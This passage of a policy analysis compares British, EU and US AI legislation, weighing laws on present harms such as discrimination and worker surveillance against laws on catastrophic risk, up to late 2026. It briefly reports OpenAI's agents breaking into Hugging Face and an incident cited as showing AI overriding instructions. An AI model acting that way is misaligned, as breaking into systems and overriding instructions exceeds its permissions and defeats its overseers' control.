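The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee came close to the harm-first view in February 2024. In its report on large language models, it said the government had focused on too narrow an idea of AI safety. It called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and thought it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, the committee also told the government that it "cannot sit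 on its hands" while developers exploited other people's work. It wanted a way for rights-holders to check training data, which would go further than the EU's list of domain names.

The committee did not rule out loss of control. A passage quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* describes people who "gradually hand over control" to systems beyond their understanding. The committee's three-year forecast on existential risk has only a few months left and looks likely to hold, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face well within that period.

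A year later, in February 2025, the government narrowed the work of the AI Safety Institute, which it had founded in November 2023 to examine frontier models. Three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would study weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

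Here a public body did stop working on a present harm while it kept working on catastrophic ones. But it also worked on fraud and abuse, which are present harms too, so the government was separating security from rights more than future harms from present ones. Kyle presented the change as a way to support economic growth. It also came less than a month after the return to office of Donald Trump, whose administration disliked work on bias. Either factor could explain the decision even if the government had not become more worried about catastrophe.

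In July 2024, Britain's Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. Evidence published by the UK Parliament includes a complaint that the planned bill would be unable to deal with systems like ChatGPT, because ministers had described it as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a peer made nearly the opposite complaint, that ministers regulated how people use AI and neglected how companies develop it. The peer added that the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft bill.

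### Two committees and a prime minister

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers from several parties, tried to satisfy both aims. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and less able to prevent harm.

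Its proposals, as Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* sets them out, would create a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator:

- People would learn when AI significantly affects them, and could seek remedies without prohibitive costs.
- Uses with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance.
- Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute, which would gain legal powers.
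- The law would ban some uses, such as inferring emotions, and also the development of very powerful AI that might evade human control.

The last of these resembles Sanders's superintelligence ban, although it comes from a committee whose main subjects were equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. The committee had heard from Roman Yampolskiy about superintelligence. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the committee's report cites OpenAI's July incident as evidence that AI can override instructions. Data workers' pay is not one of the report's main themes.

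Some regulators were less convinced that Britain needs new law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Existing law does sometimes work. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain, it made the terms fairer to consumers, and the competition authority promised to keep watching. But Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it, and those that gave evidence in February wanted more money and closer cooperation.

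A second committee concentrated on safety. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to stop an unsafe model. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the MPs want a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training and block products. They also want a clear liability regime and better protection for whistleblowers, which would help with present harms. Their bill would be narrower than the first committee's, but the two overlap enough for ministers to combine them.

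The government has so far accepted neither bill. In its response to the human rights committee, it did not commit to an AI bill, a new regulator or legal powers for the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

In the week of 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that humans must always retain control over AI. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a cyberattack, which he suspected AI tools had enabled, and the AI Security Institute had written to him about systems that might soon improve themselves. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the *Financial Times* as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July.

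Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI useful and out of the wrong hands. None mentions discrimination or working conditions. The Budget added £500 million to test frontier AI, fund cyber defences, and protect schools, hospitals and councils.

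So fear of catastrophe got the prime minister's time and some money within days, while the human rights report had waited two months for a noncommittal answer. This supports the distraction hypothesis about attention, but it does not show that concern about catastrophe replaced a law on present harms, because ministers had also declined to give the institute legal powers. Developers' cooperation with the institute is still voluntary, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

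### Which provisions have taken effect

The table shows the position in early December 2026. It leaves out the EU's directives on platform work and product liability, which cover much more than AI. "Both" means a provision could address present harms and catastrophic risk.

| Provision | Aim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on social scoring and most emotion inference at work | Present harm | In force since February 2025 |
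| EU ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | Present harm | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU rules on disclosing chatbots and deepfakes | Present harm | In force since August 2026 |
| EU training-data summaries and copyright policies | Present harm | In force since August 2025; enforceable by the Commission since August 2026 |
| EU duties for hiring and other listed high-risk uses | Present harm | Delayed to December 2027 |
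| EU duties for AI in regulated products | Present harm | Delayed to August 2028 |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Both, though the code stresses catastrophe | In force since August 2025; enforceable by the Commission since August 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Both | Dropped in 2025 |
| British institute's work on bias | Present harm | Dropped as a focus in 2025 |
| British bill on the most powerful models | Catastrophe | Delayed: promised in 2024, no bill yet |
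| British legal duty to submit new models for testing | Catastrophe | Proposed by the human rights committee; no government commitment |

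## How US lawmakers have chosen between the two aims

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. States have written most of the country's AI rules, usually in separate bills for separate problems, so a governor can sign a bill on catastrophic risk and veto one on hiring software within weeks of each other. This makes it easier than in Europe to see which aim legislators preferred. Since 2025, the White House and some members of Congress have also tried to use preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, to stop states from writing such rules.

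### California, 2024 and 2025

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was California's first attempt to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. It would have applied to models larger and more expensive than any then available. According to The Nation (2024), developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that these models would not cause a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

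OpenAI opposed the bill, as Gluck (2024) notes in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported it. The Assembly passed it 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), although Nancy Pelosi, a Californian congresswoman, said it would damage innovation. Other members of Congress opposed it in a letter that raised different problems, including workplace displacement. In The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, Wiener calls their argument "bad-faith whataboutism" and says members of Congress had never lobbied against one of his state bills before. Whatever their motives, they were using present harms as a reason to reject a rule on catastrophe, even though rejecting it did not help displaced workers.

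California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or worked in a high-risk setting. By that reasoning, he should have favoured a bill about software that decides whom to hire or fire.

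Newsom then set up a working group, whose report informed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. One of the group's members, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, ran a start-up with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which The New Republic treats as a sign of industry influence. SB 53 dropped the demand for reasonable assurance. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A company with a weak plan could therefore comply by publishing the plan and carrying it out. Developers must also report serious incidents and may not punish whistleblowers. Anthropic backed the bill, most of its large rivals did not, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

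Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have regulated the software that employers use to hire, promote, discipline and dismiss workers. According to the National Law Review, employers would have had to give workers and job applicants written notice of AI's role in these decisions.

Newsom said he shared the concern behind SB 7 but objected to requiring notices from "any business using even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reports. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, thanked him for listening to "a broad, diverse coalition" of opponents (CalChamber (2025)). Legislators had already weakened the bill to win over such opponents. So in 2025 California's governor chose a disclosure law on catastrophic risk over one for workers.

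### California in 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organisations that check AI models. AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. They must keep their records for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

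An earlier, quite different version of SB 813, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have protected developers from claims for injury and property damage if a private body had certified their models. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies. CalChamber and the Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, opposed this version. The protection would have weakened accountability in the name of safety, because a victim could have lost her claim through an auditor's mistake.

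OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California's standards would differ from everyone else's (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). The audits cover whatever state law requires of a company, so they could serve either aim, and their usefulness will depend on those requirements. An auditor might check a frontier developer's safety plan or a chatbot's protections for children, since SB 1119, another law signed that week, requires independent child safety audits.

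On 30 September Newsom signed SB 947, a new No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss someone. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and CalChamber led the opposition, complaining of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". Other workplace bills Newsom signed that day require employers to give written notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs and bar them from using biometric data to predict a worker's emotional state, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

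SB 947 is narrower than SB 7 because its main rule covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. The word "solely" also leaves room for evasion, since a manager who approves 200 dismissals in an afternoon has technically reviewed them. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on whether managers have the time and authority to disagree with the software. Because the law binds employers, it may not help independent contractors, including many of the data workers whose accounts a platform can lock. Still, SB 947 prohibits some conduct, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe what they do.

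*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists more laws from the same day that address present harms. Developers of clinical decision tools must take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias, and nobody may delete a digital watermark. One law on the list, AB 1864, addresses catastrophic risk without regulating AI. It requires companies that make genetic material to order to verify their customers and check what they send out. This is resilience in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because it makes an engineered pathogen harder to produce whether or not a chatbot helped to design it.

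### New York, Illinois, Utah and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, as SB 53 does. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the act. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Penalties under the state laws are small. Tech Times puts the maximum at between $1 million and $3 million per incident, so a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose at most 0.6 per cent of that revenue per incident.

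Bills on catastrophic risk can fail even in Republican states with Republican sponsors. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia proposed requiring large developers to publish a safety plan, and those with popular chatbots to publish a child protection plan as well. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce the legislation.

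Colorado had the most ambitious law on present harms. Its 2024 AI Act banned algorithmic discrimination, required impact assessments and created a duty of care, which required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination by their systems. Legislators first postponed its start from February to June 2026. By March, all three provisions were set to be removed, according to *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026). The paper also claims that more than 150 industry lobbyists "apparently" worked against the law. xAI and the US Justice Department both sued to block it.

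On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". A rejected applicant in Denver may now learn that software assessed her, but she is less likely to find out whether anyone tested it for bias. Industry lobbying and federal pressure worked in the same direction, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

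### Attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, forced the vote, and worker and consumer groups had campaigned against the moratorium. Few senators would openly defend it, but the vote does not show which kind of AI law the Senate wanted, because the moratorium would have blocked state rules on both hiring software and frontier models.

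Republican leaders soon tried again, with new language that Quinlan (2025) described that November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

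### The Great American AI Act and its trade

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the most detailed federal proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Like SB 53, it set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), a model would have to cause the harm by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack or acting autonomously without meaningful human oversight.

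Many of the present harms in this dispute fall outside that definition:

- A hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men costs them wages, but it kills nobody and damages no property.
- A false facial recognition match can put an innocent man in jail, but one arrest is far below the threshold.
- A data worker's trauma comes from the material her employer gives her to read, and not from anything a model does.
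- A fake sexual image can ruin a woman's life without causing any loss that the definition counts.

The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans and let licensed independent auditors check them every six months. The auditors would have looked at cybersecurity, biosecurity, other weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Companies that broke the rules would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, about seven times its budget.

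In return, states would have lost for three years the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office named two Californian examples, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026): AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated content.

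The draft directly traded one aim for the other. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had asked for disclosure of training data in 2023, and an illustrator who wants to know whether a developer used her pictures has little else to go on. The draft would have taken away California's training-data summaries and given her an audit of whether the developer's model could help someone build a weapon. Giving up watermarking is even stranger, because the pause letter also called for it.

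The AFL-CIO, a federation of unions representing 15 million workers, called its position a "hard no". The presidents of the main teachers' and flight attendants' unions described the draft as "a giveaway to the AI industry". In its letter, the federation said it expected workers to lose protections against firing by algorithm, automated manipulation of wages and surveillance by AI.

The draft left states free to regulate how people use AI and to enforce labour law, so a rule like SB 947, which binds the employer who uses the software, would probably have survived. The unions seem to have had more reason to fear for rules that bind software companies. If a state required those companies to show managers why a program had flagged a worker, they would have to comply while developing the product, and could argue that the rule regulated development. In June, 203 state legislators warned in a letter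 that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. A lawsuit can take two or three years, about as long as the preemption was supposed to last.

The unions would also get little in return for what they gave up. The draft included research on AI's effects on jobs but no federal ban on automated firing. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that it did nothing about discrimination, deepfakes, harm to young people or consumer fraud, though it did include tougher criminal penalties for fraud committed with AI.

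Groups that worry mainly about catastrophe also opposed the trade. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption "a generational mistake", and his group advertised against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on loss of control but said that state laws did far more for child safety and consumer protection. Supporters of the combined approach have reason to fear that one camp will trade away the other's priorities, but these groups declined to do so here. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google and Microsoft, supported the draft.

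### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate's draft

Obernolte and Trahan split their bill into 11 bills because eight House committees might have claimed a say over one that large. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying that it covers only a "handful of companies". The act applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and requires transparency, incident reports and independent audits.

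The FRONTIER Act also has a narrower preemption clause than the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. AB 2013 might survive, because the training data summary it requires is not obviously a disclosure about risk, though a developer could argue otherwise. Though the Act itself addresses catastrophic risk, its clause would mainly displace state laws on the same subject, such as the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which cover exactly those three areas.

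By September the bill had not had a hearing. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for one in November and a full House vote in December. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a different version, with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts this among a series of setbacks for the industry. Somebody would still have to decide which state laws are more protective, which is easy when a state sets a higher fine but hard when it requires a different kind of audit.

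In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Senate aides told Reuters in September that the bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in court. Stan (2026) relays the report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* and notes that the draft would also override state AI laws and that the senators had not published a text.

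Four months after Colorado repealed a duty of care to prevent discrimination, US senators were considering one to prevent catastrophe. The federal duty would come with the power to stop a company from releasing a model, which no Colorado official would have had. But the senators had not yet agreed on anything, and Cruz had cancelled one committee session on AI to concentrate on child safety.

### The White House accord and the midterm elections

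On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord in which the companies promised to "self-police" through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it could serve either aim or neither, depending on what each company asks its auditor to check. Newsom signed SB 947 the next day and criticised Trump for the lack of a comprehensive federal law.

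In the same month, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Some critics on the left thought new federal law was unnecessary, at least as an emergency measure. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why anyone would panic when they could just use existing laws, and suggested that AI companies might want a slowdown because they were burning through money. The lawsuits against OpenAI suggest that existing law covers some of the break-ins, but it does not clearly let anyone stop a dangerous test before it starts.

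The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so the result does not show whether those voters were worried about jobs, electricity bills or threats to their lives.

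The new majority has not settled on an aim. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and her new version of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence. Senator Ed Markey's *AI Accountability Agenda* lists bills on present harms, including one that would ban dangerous speed quotas in warehouses and make companies tell workers their quotas. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special AI committee, in order to protect their own committees' powers.

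Obernolte's December vote looks unlikely. Trahan had not released the full text of her version by the end of November. On 1 December, three speakers from a state legislature, a trade group and EPIC discussed preemption at a conference in Washington as an open question for the next Congress. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that none of the three was confident of a comprehensive law within a year. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill, but the AI provisions with the most support there concerned chip exports to China.

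### Do lawmakers favour catastrophe bills that companies support?

In October 2026 MIT Technology Review argued that lawmakers favour bills on catastrophic risk that the industry backs. If so, bills on present harms should fail when companies oppose them, and bills on catastrophic risk should pass when companies approve of them. The table adds two relevant laws. California's AB 316 bans the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. Unions supported it, while CalChamber and the technology association TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In 2026 Governor Ned Lamont signed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked him to veto it.

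| Measure | Main aim | Status in early December 2026 | Industry's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Vetoed in 2024 | OpenAI against; Musk for |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | In force | Anthropic for; most large rivals did not back it |
| California SB 7 | Present harm | Vetoed in 2025 | CalChamber against |
| California AB 316 | Both | In force | CalChamber and TechNet against |
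| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Both | Signed in 2026; register due by 2029 | OpenAI for; Business Software Alliance against |
| California SB 947 | Present harm | Signed in 2026 | CalChamber against |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Takes effect in January 2027 | Technology investors funded a campaign against its sponsor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophe | Signed in 2026 | Not clear |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Present harm | Replaced by a weaker law in 2026 | xAI sued; industry lobbyists against |
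| Connecticut SB 5 | Both | Signed in 2026 | CCIA against |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophe | In committee; being rewritten | A large trade group backed the June draft it came from |

SB 7 and Colorado fit the claim well. SB 947, AB 316 and Connecticut's law do not, because legislators passed them over trade groups' objections. The industry also does not seem to have been enthusiastic about the catastrophic-risk laws that passed. One large company openly supported SB 53, and a well-funded campaign opposed the RAISE Act's sponsor.

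California's record better fits another pattern, in which a broad bill fails after companies object and a narrower one passes a year later. SB 1047 came back as SB 53 without its requirement for reasonable assurance, and SB 7 came back as SB 947 without its notices for job applicants. In both cases, business opposition seems to have delayed the legislation by a year and weakened it, whichever aim the bill served.

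The number of companies a bill affects may also matter more than its aim. A frontier law binds perhaps a dozen developers, while a law on workplace software binds every employer that uses it, including restaurants and hospitals, and so brings in a much larger lobby. Newsom was objecting to breadth when he complained about "any business using even the most innocuous tools". If this explanation is right, bills on present harms are at a disadvantage in legislatures mainly because so many organisations cause those harms.

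These 11 rows are a small and well-publicised selection. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed, so about 88 per cent failed or stalled. A proper test would mean sorting all 1,134 bills by aim and by who lobbied, then comparing how often each kind became law.

The bills from the June draft that have advanced furthest in Congress are those that went to the House Science Committee, which oversees research and technology programmes. The committee approved them in July, and they do not concern catastrophe. By September, the FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing and the Senate's draft had no published text. MIT Technology Review's argument fits the negotiations better than the bills' progress, since the senators' talks concern catastrophe. Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that disclosure and outside audits could move quickly because both the large developers and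 the safety advocates already supported them. The magazine's claim depends on roughly this mechanism, in which legislators take up whatever meets the least resistance. But Congress has passed none of these bills, and companies have not won the preemption they wanted most. Trahan's rewrite would remove most of it from the FRONTIER Act. If the new Congress passes her version over the industry's objections, it will have put catastrophe first without favouring the companies.
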